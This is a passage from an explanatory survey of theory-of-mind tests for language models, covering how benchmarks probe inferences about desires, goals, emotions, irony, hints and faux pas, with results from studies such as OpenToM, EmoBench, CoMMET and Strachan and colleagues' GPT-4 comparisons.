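In the café example, a coffee lover who thinks the café is open is nine times as likely to go in as to walk past. Under this rule, going in must be worth about 2.2 units more to that person than walking past, since ln 9 ≈ 2.2.

Ying and colleagues tested LIRAS on Baker's food trucks and on a puzzle about an astronaut who crosses alien terrain and can collect packages on the way. An astronaut who leaves a package behind may not want it or may dislike the ground around it, so observers have to infer preferences for packages and terrain together. Such questions have no certain answer, so the researchers measured how closely each system's ratings correlated with people's average ratings, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

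| System | Food trucks: beliefs | Food trucks: desires | Astronaut: rewards | Astronaut: costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.03 | 0.15 | −0.20 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| LIRAS without the Bayesian program | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.20 | −0.08 |
| LIRAS | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

LIRAS uses Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small model that did badly both alone and when it was given the formal model but had to draw the conclusions itself. This suggests that misreading the pictures was not its only difficulty. LIRAS had a less consistent advantage over o3, a stronger reasoning model. In maze puzzles where people infer which gem a player is heading for, o3 agreed with people about as well as LIRAS did on four of the five sets and clearly less well on the other. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and LIRAS works only on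 grids whose rules are stated in the instructions.

Doering and colleagues' 2026 system learns from a person's past journeys, which can help separate a change of belief from a lack of desire. If someone has stopped at a café for months but has walked past it all week, they may well think it has closed. The system compares a sample of a simulated walker's earlier journeys with the latest ones to estimate which of 24 places the walker likes and which they believe are open. It then predicts a destination from those two estimates and the walk so far.

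A user can edit the system's estimate of a walker's desires or beliefs and see how the prediction changes. When the researchers changed a walker's preferences to favour another type of activity, the predicted destinations moved towards places suited to it. When they marked a place as closed in the walker's beliefs, the system became less likely to predict it, although the effect was complex. They could train and check the system only because they had written the walkers' beliefs and desires themselves. Records of real journeys do not include this information, so it is uncertain how well the method would work on actual people.

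### Testing language models on wants and goals

Most of this work involves building special systems. Fewer studies test ordinary language models on desires and goals, and some of those tests require little inference. NegotiationToM, released by Chunkit Chan and colleagues in 2024, is among the more demanding. It uses written negotiations from an earlier collection, in which pairs of people play campers dividing up food, water and firewood. The model must infer what each negotiator wants, what they believe the other wants and what they intend by their remarks.

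Desires are hard to read in a negotiation because a camper who needs water may pretend to care about firewood so they can trade it away later. The answers can also change from one round to the next. But Chen and colleagues note that the model only observes the negotiation, and that some models may have been trained on the earlier collection.

*Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) uses StorySim to test whether models can infer characters' goals in stories that a program generates. The researchers specify a few key events and the program fills in the rest at random, so a model is very unlikely to have seen the story before. In a typical goal story, about eight people move between a hallway and several rooms. Frank enters room 2, returns to the hallway and enters room 4, and each time Bob turns up in the same place shortly afterwards. The model has to say who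 Bob is trying to follow.

Getachew and Saparov compared the goal questions with first- and second-order belief questions and with questions about preferences. Every model they tested, including GPT-5.4, got its lowest score on the goal questions. The models' ranking also changed from task to task. OpenAI's o3-mini was best on three of the four tasks but worst on second-order beliefs.

This result doesn't show that models understand goals less well than beliefs. A first-order belief question in StorySim requires a model to track two people, while working out whom Bob is following requires it to compare his movements with everybody else's, which may be harder for reasons unrelated to goals. A model could also answer the goal question without any idea of what Bob wants, by noticing whose movements resemble his. Getachew and Saparov compared their second-order belief questions with matched questions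 about events alone, and models did better on the matched questions. A similar comparison for the goal questions would show how much of the difficulty comes from keeping track of movements.

The sample preference question shows a different weakness. As people stroll round a gallery, James asks Kevin how anyone could like the painting in front of them. The model has to say who, from Kevin's perspective, probably doesn't enjoy paintings. James has almost said so himself, and the model doesn't have to predict which other paintings he might like.

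### Predicting a particular person's taste

Most desire tests only check whether a model recognises that two people's tastes differ, or what somebody has just shown they like. In Repacholi and Gopnik's study, infants saw the experimenter enjoy broccoli and then only had to give her broccoli. But a friend choosing a birthday present for Nadia has to use what Nadia has liked before to predict how she will react to something new.

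Winter and Lakhany (2026), in *Cross-Model Humor Preference Modeling with Cards Against Humanity*, point out that ATOMS has no category for this ability. They tested it with a party game in which players complete a sentence with the card they think a judge will find funniest. Claude Opus 4.5 was the player and GPT-4o was the judge. They found 244 choices between two cards on which the models consistently disagreed, and used 97 as examples and the other 147 as the test.

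| What the player had to go on | Judge's choice predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Only its own preference | 0.7% |
| An instruction to pick the card the judge would prefer | 19.0% |
| The same, with the judge named as GPT-4o | 25.9% |
| The judge's 97 earlier choices | 72.8% |
| Those choices with the judge's reasons | 82.3% |

Guessing would give 50%. The player scored well below that even when told to think about the judge and told who the judge was, so it was mostly choosing by its own preferences. Showing it the judge's past choices improved its score. Adding the judge's reasons helped further, presumably because a stated liking for absurdity is easier to apply to a new joke than a list of past winners.

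However, the two models disagreed on every example and test question, so a player could have scored about 99% by always choosing the card it rated *less* funny. Some of the improvement may come from the player detecting that the judge's preferences were the opposite of its own. Repacholi and Gopnik addressed the same problem by including infants whose tastes matched the experimenter's. The card game could address it by mixing agreements with disagreements, and using several judges would test whether the player can tell their preferences apart.

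### What this means for an assistant

To help people, an assistant has to infer what they want and then act on it. The card game provides some direct evidence about that inference. When the two models' preferences differed, telling the player to consider the judge's preference was not enough to stop it from following its own. The player needed a record of the judge's previous choices, and an assistant has no such record for a new user. However, the judge was a model and the test included only cases where the two disagreed, so the scores do not show how often an assistant would misjudge a typical person.

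*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) examined the second step with real conversations from counselling sessions, emotional support chats and attempts to persuade somebody to donate to charity. In one task, 14 models read part of a conversation and had to identify a speaker's beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions, knowledge and level of trust. Most models got at least 80% right.

In the other task, the models saw only a description of those six states and had to choose which of four continuations fitted it. One description might be of a client who wants to drink less but doubts that it is possible. Most models scored about 25% or lower, no better than guessing, but Gemini 3 Pro scored about 83%. When the researchers gave its reasoning to weaker models, their scores rose by up to 76 percentage points.

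A model can therefore name what somebody wants and still fail to work out what follows from it. The size of the gap depends on an artificial feature of the second task, in which the researchers hid the conversation. The models' scores rose as the researchers restored it bit by bit. Yadav and colleagues attribute the rise to a shortcut, in which a model picks the continuation that stays on topic. An assistant can normally see the conversation and use the same clues. The task was also hard for people. The researchers discarded nearly half of the questions after human review, although an expert then answered all 20 questions in a sample correctly.

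The models received all six states together, so the result does not show whether they had more trouble using desires than beliefs. Yadav and colleagues also did not measure whether a model gave better help when it understood the speaker's wishes. But their result shows that asking a model only to name a desire can overestimate how well the model can use it.

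## What belief questions miss about emotions

How people feel about an event usually depends on what they want and what they believe. A belief question tests only belief, so a model can answer it correctly and still be unable to tell whether the character is happy.

### Ella's can of cola

In 1989, Paul Harris and colleagues used a story about an elephant to show how beliefs and desires combine to produce emotions. Suppose Ella the elephant loves cola and hates milk. While she is out, a monkey replaces the cola in her can with milk. She comes home thirsty and sees the can. She is pleased until she takes a sip, because she thinks she is about to get what she wants.

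The table shows what happens if Ella's taste changes, or if she watches the monkey make the swap.

| Ella loves | Did she see the swap? | What she thinks is in the can | How she feels when she sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cola | No | Cola | Pleased |
| Cola | Yes | Milk | Disappointed |
| Milk | No | Cola | Disappointed |
| Milk | Yes | Milk | Pleased |

The can holds milk every time. If Ella doesn't notice the swap, she thinks it holds cola, whichever drink she likes. The right answer to the belief question is therefore "cola" whether she is pleased or disappointed.

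Children can often identify a character's false belief before they can identify the emotion that follows from it. In *Is Little Red Riding Hood afraid of her grandmother?* (1999), Joël Bradmetz and Roland Schneider found that many children who knew the girl mistook the wolf for her grandmother still said she was afraid.

Ella's story requires only a choice between a good feeling and a bad one. To explain more specific feelings, many psychologists use appraisal theory, which holds that emotions arise from how people evaluate an event. *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026), a set of real-life stories for testing language models, uses five kinds of evaluation: whether the event matters to the person, how certain they are about it, whether it fits what they want, how much control they have, and who is responsible. Suppose Nadia finds her cake gone. If she blames Ben, she will probably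 be angry with him. If she remembers telling him to help himself, she may be annoyed with herself, and if the shop downstairs sells the same cake, she may hardly care. In all three cases, she had the same false belief that the cake was in the fridge.

### Atypical, mixed, hidden and moral emotions

Many events usually cause a particular emotion, such as pride after winning or sadness after losing something, so a solver can often guess the answer without thinking about the person involved. On harder questions, that guess is wrong or incomplete.

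*ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) includes an example of an atypical emotion. Mike wins a piano competition and his brother praises him, but Mike feels guilty, not proud. The model has to choose the reason from four options. The most convincing is that his brother has been working so hard to pay for the lessons that he has no free time. Another is that Mike made a serious mistake in the competition and worries that somebody will find out, which is not absurd but would explain anxiety better than guilt.

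*EmoBench* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of mixed emotions in which two friends, Annie and Mark, enter the same competition and Annie comes first. Mark is happy for her and disappointed for himself, so an answer key that allowed only one of these feelings would be wrong.

In the hidden-emotion story on Henry Wellman and David Liu's scale for preschoolers, an older child tells a mean joke about a boy called Matt and everybody laughs. Matt doesn't want the others to see how he feels, because they would call him a baby. The child taking the test says how Matt really feels and how he tries to look, and passes if the second answer is happier than the first. To answer, the child has to consider what Matt wants other people to believe about his feelings.

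Moral emotions can make people feel bad even when they get what they want. In 1988, Gertrud Nunner-Winkler and Beate Sodian asked children about a character who steals sweets and gets away with it. Most four-year-olds said the thief would feel good because he had got what he wanted. Most eight-year-olds said he would feel bad. The younger children's answer follows from the rule that works for Ella, which is one reason not to treat her story as a general test of emotional understanding.

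Psychologists have studied these cases unevenly. Of the 198 studies of emotion in the review behind the ATOMS list, 107 tested hidden emotions, 44 atypical ones, 16 mixed ones and only 8 moral ones. Hidden emotions were probably studied most largely because Wellman and Liu's scale, which tests them, is popular.

### Faces, situations and empathy

A person can often tell that somebody is upset without working out why. In 2014, Geoffrey Bird and Essi Viding proposed a model of empathy that separates three processes. One classifies signals such as a facial expression or a tone of voice. Another links situations to typical feelings, so an observer can infer that people in black at a cemetery are probably sad. The third, theory of mind, represents what a particular person thinks and feels. It would let the observer realise that the widow is relieved because her husband had been in pain for years.

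The ATOMS reviewers used this model to decide which tests to include, and left out those that only required children to classify emotional signals. Some tests for AI models make a similar division. *EmoBench-M* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for multimodal models, separates basic emotion recognition from the analysis of socially complex emotions.

Recognizing a feeling, sharing it (empathy) and responding to it kindly are three different things. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) reports on nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The models best at perceiving emotions often failed to stay empathetic throughout a conversation. A high score for naming feelings is therefore weak evidence that a model will comfort someone well.

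### Patients who pass belief tests

Studies of brain damage offer some evidence that people's understanding of beliefs and their understanding of feelings can be impaired separately. In a 2005 study, Simone Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues tested 26 patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex (at the front of the brain), 13 patients with damage further back, and 13 healthy people. The tasks involved second-order false-belief stories, ironic remarks and faux pas.

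Patients with damage to the ventromedial region, the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex, did significantly worse than the two comparison groups on irony and faux pas, but not on the false-belief stories. Patients with damage on the right side had the most severe difficulties. Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues concluded that the ventromedial patients had trouble with affective theory of mind, which concerns feelings, but not with cognitive theory of mind, which concerns beliefs.

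However, irony and faux pas differ from a false-belief story in more than emotion. They also require knowledge of manners, and they may be harder. In 2007 Shamay-Tsoory and Judith Aharon-Peretz used a more closely matched task, in which a cartoon face called Yoni appears on a screen with a picture in each corner. Participants say which picture Yoni is thinking of (a cognitive question) or which one he loves (an affective question). Healthy people made fewer mistakes on the affective questions, but patients with ventromedial damage did not. The cognitive questions were hardest for patients with extensive prefrontal damage. The researchers described the two abilities as only partly separable.

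Yoni's expression is a clue in the affective questions, so patients who cannot read faces might fail them even if they can infer feelings from a situation. The groups were also small, and injuries rarely follow the boundaries of a brain region. In 2012 Leopold and colleagues studied war veterans with head injuries and linked poor affective theory of mind to damage on the left side of the ventromedial region, not the right. These studies give researchers good reason to test beliefs and feelings separately, but they do not establish that the brain has a separate system for each.

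### OpenToM's rubber duck

*OpenToM* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) allows a direct comparison of how language models handle beliefs and feelings, because it includes questions about both on the same stories. It was designed to give characters reasons for what they do, unlike Anne, who moves Sally's marble for no stated reason. In one story, Sam loves a rubber duck, but Amy thinks he hates it, so she hides it in her own backpack to be considerate. Sam sees her do it but does not know that she meant well, so his attitude to what she did is probably negative.

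The story includes a mistaken belief about Sam's taste so that a model can't answer from Amy's personality alone. Without that belief, considerate people would usually do things that others like. Even so, emotion takes up little of the benchmark, since only one of the 23 questions for each story is about attitude.

The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, for GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest of the six models that Xu and colleagues tested in the winter of 2023–24. For each possible answer, F1 combines how often the model is right when it gives that answer with how often it gives that answer when it is correct. The researchers averaged the scores over the possible answers so that a model could not do well by always choosing the most common one. The last column shows how well three people agreed with one another.

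| Question about Sam | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | SimToM | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does he think the duck is still where it was? | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Where exactly does he think it is? | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| How does he think the move affects access to the duck, or how full a container is? | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| What is his attitude to the move? | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.86 |

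Xu and colleagues conclude that leading models do well on some questions about the physical world but badly on those about characters' psychological states. The step-by-step results support this for two of the three kinds of belief question. But GPT-4 Turbo did no better on exact locations than on attitudes, whichever method it used. This may be partly because a story can give a location as a room, a container or even a house.

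SimToM, which removes events a character does not know about, raised the score on whether the duck had moved but lowered the score on attitude. This fits the expectation that filtering events helps more with beliefs than with feelings, although it did not help with exact locations either.

Many of GPT-4 Turbo's mistakes about attitudes matched the personality of the character who moved the object. When the model wrongly called a positive attitude negative, that character was inconsiderate or contrary more than 95% of the time. Those are two of the benchmark's three personalities, so we would expect about 67% if personality made no difference. The model seems to have judged the character who moved the object instead of considering what the observer knew and liked.

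The newer results on OpenToM are less clear. In October 2026, *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* compared attitude questions with first-order belief questions about access and fullness. The three models' accuracy on attitude questions ranged from slightly lower than on belief questions to 8.5 percentage points higher. These were small open models that did badly on both, so the results do not show whether attitude questions are still harder for leading models.

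### EmoBench and newer models

In EmoBench's 200 questions on emotional understanding, the model has to choose both the emotion and its cause, and gets credit only if both are right. In one story, Susan gets a job offer after a long search and starts to cry. Her mother walks in at that moment and runs to hug her. The mother is nervous because she doesn't know about the offer and sees only that her daughter is crying, but models tended to answer that she is delighted about the job.

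GPT-4 got 59.8% of these questions right in English and 54.1% in Chinese, compared with under 3% for random guessing. In English, it scored 72% on complex emotions, including mixed ones, but only 50% on perspective-taking, where people in the story know different things. So some of the hardest emotion questions also required reasoning about beliefs or knowledge. Telling the model to reason step by step did not help.

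Human participants did slightly better than GPT-4 on average. That gap may overstate how well people do in general, because Sabour and colleagues accepted only volunteers who had answered six sample questions from the benchmark correctly. GPT-4 was the strongest model in the study, which appeared in February 2024 and also tested GPT-3.5 and smaller models such as Llama 2.

Later models have largely mastered simple emotion questions. *CoMMET* gives credit for a story only if the model answers every question about it correctly. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and even the older GPT-4o scored 100% on its emotion stories. On stories that combine beliefs with emotions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 100% and GPT-5.4 95%. People scored between 63% and 88% on the two categories, but they answered very few stories, and some overthought them or missed details.

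Explaining an emotion can be much harder than naming it. In one CoMMET story, Leo asks his mother for a red race car, then shouts that he would rather have a blue robot, but the shop is noisy and she does not hear. The race cars have sold out, so she buys him a robot and apologises that the shop had none of the toy he asked for. Leo opens the bag and is surprised. To explain why, a model has to infer that Leo thought his mother had heard him, and so took her apology to mean the shop had no robots. Models often answered instead that Leo thought she did not know he had changed his mind. On stories of this type, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 57% from the text alone and 29% with pictures added, while GPT-5.4 scored 48% and 57%. People scored 25%. The benchmark classifies these stories under belief and desire, but most of the errors come from a question about an emotion.

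### Who decides what a character feels

A program can compute where a character thinks an object is, but a person usually has to judge how the character feels. For ToMBench, the researchers wrote the questions and answered one another's. When two of them disagreed, they discussed and revised the question, and if they still disagreed, they brought in a third researcher. Their final agreement was 99.8% on 420 emotion questions. Because this was measured after those discussions, it does not show how often people would disagree if they judged the characters' emotions independently.

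OpenToM provides a better estimate because its three annotators worked independently. They agreed on 99% of location questions and 87% of attitude questions. Xu and colleagues also made the attitudes as obvious as they could, by having one character do something that clashed sharply with what the other liked. People would probably disagree more about subtler stories. Chen and colleagues note in their survey that OpenToM does not fully capture the complexity of human emotions. Part of the reason is that its stories were designed to make annotators agree.

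Cultural differences also make emotion questions difficult. EmoBench includes a story about Anna, who comes from a culture where lateness is rude, and Jonah, who does not. If Anna is late to meet him, she is embarrassed and he is unbothered. This story states the norms, but most stories leave them out, so the answer key depends on the norms of whoever wrote it. OpenToM's annotators were all computer science graduate students at a British university.

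ToMBench tested people only in Chinese and used their scores as the human baseline for both Chinese and English. It cited a study by Elisabeth Bradford and colleagues, which found that native speakers of the two languages perform similarly on theory-of-mind tasks. But that study used a version of the unexpected-contents test, in which participants judge what somebody expects to find in a tube. People in two countries can give similar answers on that test and still disagree about emotions, such as when to feel ashamed.

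These problems are an argument for belief questions. A test can reliably rank two models that score 88% and 92% if people agree with one another 99% of the time, but not if they agree only 87% of the time. However, disagreement cannot explain GPT-4 Turbo's score on attitudes, which was far below the level of human agreement. People also disagree on questions that aren't about feelings. OpenToM's annotators agreed on only 87% of the first-order questions about access and fullness, which depend on what a character believes. Lower agreement is a good reason to ignore small differences between models on emotion questions, but not to leave those questions out.

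### Graded answers, self-reports and spread

Some researchers have tried to make the answer key less rigid. *EQ-Bench* (2023) has 60 questions in which a model rates how strongly a character in a dialogue feels certain emotions, so an answer can be nearly right. For EmoBench's other 200 questions, which ask for the best response to an emotional problem, four annotators each divided one point among the options in quarters. An annotator who slightly preferred one reply could give it 0.75 and another 0.25. Sabour and colleagues then averaged the points and counted only the highest-scoring option as correct, so models got no partial credit for choosing another option.

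The expected answers can also come from theory. *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025) uses stories based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other. Appraisal theory gives the expected emotion, based on the outcome and how the player evaluates it. The paper treats these answers as a baseline rather than as fixed truths. If a model's answer differs, the error may be in its interpretation of the player or in the theory's prediction for that case.

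Another option is to ask the person who had the feeling. For *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) had 11 people hold 200 conversations with chatbots and tag their own changes of mood, using a standard list of 20 words. Eleven other models then predicted the tags from the conversations. A model that predicted "nervous" when the person had chosen "jittery" got partial credit, because the two words describe feelings that are similar in pleasantness and intensity.

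Even with partial credit, scores ranged only from 0.23 to 0.28 out of 1. The models included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did best. These scores are far below the perfect scores on CoMMET, but they are hard to interpret because participants could choose which turns to tag and may have had feelings that didn't show in what they typed. A real conversation may not contain everything the reader needs, as a story written for a test usually does.

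CAREBench collects people's accounts of their own emotions and other people's interpretations of them. A thousand participants described a recent emotional event, explained how they had seen it and chose all the emotions that applied. For 500 of the stories, five strangers read the description and judged how the writer had seen the event and what the writer had felt. The strangers tended to choose fewer emotions than the writers and to rate negative ones as slightly weaker. They were relatively more likely to choose loneliness, panic, guilt or confusion. An answer key based on the strangers' judgments would therefore differ somewhat from one based on the writers' own reports, even if the strangers agreed with each other.

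With five readings per story, researchers can also test whether a model knows how much people disagree. Suppose five readers rate how far Ben is to blame for Nadia's disappointment, on a scale from 1 to 5, and give 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A model that answers 3 five times has the average exactly right but has missed the disagreement. Sun and colleagues use a measure called the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the model's ratings would have to move, on average, to match the readers':

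(|3 − 1| + |3 − 2| + |3 − 3| + |3 − 4| + |3 − 5|) / 5 = 6 / 5 = 1.2

A model that gave the same spread of ratings as the readers would score 0.

Sun and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The stronger models matched or beat human observers on some tasks but were weaker at explaining how the writer had seen the event and at recognising positive emotions. None reproduced the variation between readers well. The models best at predicting emotions were not always the most responsive when the researchers replaced the writer's account of the event with an observer's. Some may have been associating situations with feelings, as an onlooker associates a cemetery with grief.

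## What belief questions miss about irony, hints, white lies and faux pas

To understand a remark, a listener may have to consider several mental states at once. The clearest example is a faux pas, which embarrasses or hurts somebody by accident.

### The horrible curtains

In 1999 Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues published a children's test made up of short stories about faux pas. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Jill moves into a new house, buys curtains with her mother and puts them up. Her best friend Lisa comes round, calls the curtains horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones.

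The reader has to work out three things that the story leaves unstated:

- **Knowledge:** Lisa does not know that Jill has just bought the curtains.
- **Emotion:** Jill is hurt, because Lisa has insulted something she chose.
- **Intention:** Lisa did not mean to hurt her.

If any of these changes, the remark may no longer be a faux pas.

| Version of the story | Does Lisa know the curtains are new? | Is Jill hurt? | What Lisa has done |
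|---|---|---|---|
| The original | No | Yes | Committed a faux pas |
| Jill told Lisa yesterday that she had bought them | Yes | Yes | Insulted Jill |
| Jill hates them too and bought them only because they were cheap | No | No | Said something Jill agrees with |

Lisa is equally ignorant whether Jill likes the curtains or hates them, so a question about what Lisa knows has the same answer in both cases. But Lisa commits a faux pas only if Jill likes them.

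*How Well Do Large Language Models Perform on Faux Pas Tests?* (Shapira, Zwirn and Goldberg, 2023) describes the faux pas test as a combination of two tasks, recognising a false belief and predicting an emotional reaction. Children find the combination harder than either task alone. After each of ten stories, the experimenter asks whether anyone said something they should not have, what it was, and whether the speaker knew or remembered the crucial fact, along with a question about the story's details. A child has to answer all four questions correctly to get the point for that story. Children aged nine to eleven averaged 8.2 out of 10.

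None of the four questions asks directly how the listener felt. In *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026) explain that a German version for adults adds that question.

### The same words as a white lie and as irony

Another set of stories, Francesca Happé's Strange Stories (1994), covers several kinds of speech not to be taken at face value. In one, a girl who has been hoping for a rabbit unwraps a pile of encyclopedias. She tells her parents that the present is lovely and just what she wanted. The test-taker has to say whether this is true and why she said it. The correct explanation is that she wants to spare her parents' feelings.

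Now suppose the girl says the same thing ironically to her brother, who knows about the rabbit. In both cases she believes that the encyclopedias are not what she wanted, so a question about that belief cannot distinguish the white lie from the irony. They differ because she wants her parents to believe what she says and her brother to realise that she does not mean it.

Someone who hints usually does believe the words they say. When Nadia tells Tom that it is cold, it really is cold, but she also wants him to shut the window. The hinting task, which Rhiannon Corcoran and colleagues developed in the 1990s, consists of ten everyday scenes that each end in a hint. To answer fully, a participant must explain what the speaker means and what the speaker wants the listener to do.

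| Kind of remark | Does the speaker believe the words? | What the speaker wants |
|---|---|---|
| White lie | No | The listener to believe them and feel better |
| Irony | No | The listener to notice that they are not sincere |
| Hint | Usually | The listener to do something |
| Faux pas | Yes | Nothing hurtful; the harm is accidental |

### How a listener gets from "some" to "not all"

The standard account of how listeners work out such meanings comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. In 1975 he argued that people interpret what others say by assuming that speakers are trying to cooperate, for instance by giving as much information as the listener needs. Suppose Ben checks three bottles of milk and tells Nadia, "Some of them have gone off." This would be literally true even if all three had gone off. But Nadia will probably conclude that at least one is still good, because otherwise Ben would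 have said "all". Linguists call this an implicature, something a speaker conveys without stating it.

Michael Frank and Noah Goodman turned this reasoning into a mathematical model, the rational speech act model. In a simple version, Nadia thinks it equally likely beforehand that all the bottles have gone off and that only some have. Ben can say either "some" or "all". The calculation has three steps:

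1. **A literal listener.** Someone who takes words at face value learns nothing from "some", which is true either way, and so gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. On hearing "all", this listener is certain that all the bottles have gone off.
2. **An informative speaker.** Ben chooses each word in proportion to the probability that a literal listener would then give to the truth. If all the bottles have gone off, "some" has a weight of 0.5 and "all" has a weight of 1, so he says "some" with probability 0.5 / 1.5, or 1/3. If only some have gone off, "all" would be false, so he always says "some".
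3. **A listener who considers the speaker.** Nadia uses Bayes' theorem to work backwards from Ben's word to the state of the milk:

P(not all | "some") = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 0.75

Hearing "some" therefore raises Nadia's probability of "not all" from 0.5 to 0.75. The size of the increase depends on how strongly Ben prefers informative words. If he chose words in proportion to the square of those weights, he would say "some" only a fifth of the time when all the bottles had gone off, and Nadia's probability would rise to about 0.83 instead of 0.75.

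The calculation also assumes that Ben has checked every bottle. If he has checked only two and says only what he has seen to be true, he cannot say "all", so he would say "some" whether or not all three have gone off. Nadia then learns nothing about the remaining bottle, and her probability stays at 0.5. If she thinks there is an even chance that he checked them all, he would say "some" with probability 2/3 when all three had gone off (0.5 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 1), and her probability would rise only to 0.6.

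In 2013 Noah Goodman and Andreas Stuhlmüller tested whether people reason in this way. Participants read about a speaker who had looked at one, two or all three objects in a set and then said that "some" of them had a certain property. When the speaker had seen all three, participants tended to conclude that not all of them had it. This inference was weaker when the speaker had seen only one or two. Participants apparently considered what the speaker knew when they interpreted the ordinary word "some".

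Chen and colleagues based one of the eight tasks in ToMBench on this work. In one example, almost a third of a football team's 18 players are goalkeepers, and the question is how many goalkeepers there are. The ten models did worse on average on this task than on any other, while people answered 75.5% of its questions correctly. But Chen and colleagues attribute the models' difficulty partly to weak mathematical reasoning, so a low score is poor evidence that a model fails to account for what a speaker knows.

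### GPT-4 on five tests

Strachan and colleagues made one of the most thorough comparisons of belief questions with tests of non-literal speech. In 2023 they tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 70B on false-belief stories, ironic remarks, hints, Strange Stories and faux pas. They ran each test on each model in 15 separate chats and gave each test to about 50 people, 250 in total. Follow-up experiments brought the number of human participants to 1,907.

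The table shows how the models did compared with people.

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Same, near 100% | Same, near 100% | Same, near 100% |
| Irony | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Hints | Better | About the same | Worse |
| Strange Stories | Better | About the same | Worse |
| Faux pas | Worse | Much worse, close to zero | Better |

Scores on the false-belief stories were at ceiling, so those stories alone would not have shown any of the differences in the rest of the table. In the irony test, for example, GPT-3.5 correctly identified all the sincere remarks but often misclassified ironic ones as sincere.

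Strachan and colleagues also tested small changes to the false-belief stories, like the transparent bag that Tomer Ullman used against Kosinski's claim. The GPT models did badly, as Ullman had found, but the 757 people who took this part also failed half of the altered versions. So such failures are weaker evidence against the models than they seemed.

Keller and Eisenmann report a criticism of the study: GPT-4's training data probably included the published tests. Strachan and colleagues had tried to guard against this by writing new stories for every test except irony, whose items were not publicly available. GPT-4 did about as well on the new stories as on the old ones, so it is unlikely to have simply memorized the answers, although it could still have learned the pattern that all faux pas stories follow.

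### Why GPT-4 failed the faux pas test

Strachan and colleagues scored only the last of the four questions in the faux pas test. It asks what a character knew, for example whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, and the right answer is always no. Both GPT models got low scores because of this question about knowledge, even though they correctly recognised that the listener would be hurt and sometimes explained why.

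The models almost never said that the speaker knew. They did so in only two of 349 responses. In the vast majority of their errors, they said that the story did not give enough information to be sure. Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations:

- The models could not infer what the speaker knew.
- They could think of the right explanation but could not tell which of several was most likely.
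- They could tell which was most likely but were reluctant to commit themselves to it.

To find out, the researchers instead asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or did not know. GPT-4 answered every question correctly, which supports the third explanation. GPT-3.5 also improved, but it still failed to recognise the faux pas in about 9% of cases.

However, a model that always answered "didn't know" would also get a perfect score, because the speaker is ignorant in every story. The researchers therefore wrote six new stories with three endings each. In one, Michael was an awkward boy who wrote poetry at school and has since become confident. At a reunion he meets Amanda, a former classmate. She says one of the following:

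- She remembers an awkward boy who wrote poetry and hopes he is not there tonight (faux pas).
- She asks where the bar is (neutral).
- She asks whether Michael still writes poetry (she evidently recognises him).

When the ending implied that the speaker knew, people, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were more likely to say so. Llama 2 gave much the same answers to those endings as to the neutral ones. It also said that every story included an offensive remark, as the table shows.

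| Ending | People who saw an offensive remark | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faux pas | 84% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral | 19% | 15% | 71% | 100% |
| Speaker evidently knows | 30% | 28% | 88% | 100% |

Llama 2 therefore probably scored high on the original test because its answers tended to assume ignorance and offence. GPT-4 distinguished the endings much as people did but expressed uncertainty more often, doing so in 42 of 90 responses to the neutral endings, compared with 28 of 303 for people.

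Whether this caution is a mistake depends partly on how the test is scored. The story never says that Lisa was unaware of the purchase, so "it is unclear" is literally correct. People who answer "no" assume that a best friend would not be deliberately cruel, and a faux pas test is meant to check whether someone makes that assumption. Strachan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's efforts to stop its models from inventing facts made GPT-4 cautious, but they did not test this.

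### Other faux pas results

Holl-Etten and colleagues tested GPT-4 again in November 2023, and it scored 92% in both English and German, compared with 95% for adults in an earlier study. The researchers told the model to choose the single most likely answer and to imagine itself in the characters' position. They accepted correct answers that contained hedges such as "maybe", and counted the hedges separately. GPT-4 still hedged in about 36% of its answers in English and 42% in German. Its score fits the idea that it had previously been reluctant rather than unable to answer, but the researchers also used different questions and probably a later version of the model.

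They also gave GPT-4 a test that asks which line in a conversation might upset someone. It scored 63% in English and 67% in German. In an earlier study, men scored 60% and women 70%, so ordinary adults miss many subtle slights or disagree with the answer key about them.

Reluctance cannot explain all the failures of earlier models. In a study now known as FauxPas-EAI, Shapira and colleagues tested 14 models on the ten original faux pas stories and ten control stories without a faux pas. For questions such as whether anyone had said something wrong, they required a yes or no answer and told the models to choose the most probable one if in doubt. The two best models, both versions of Google's Flan-T5, answered all four questions correctly for only four of the ten faux pas stories. ChatGPT did so for three.

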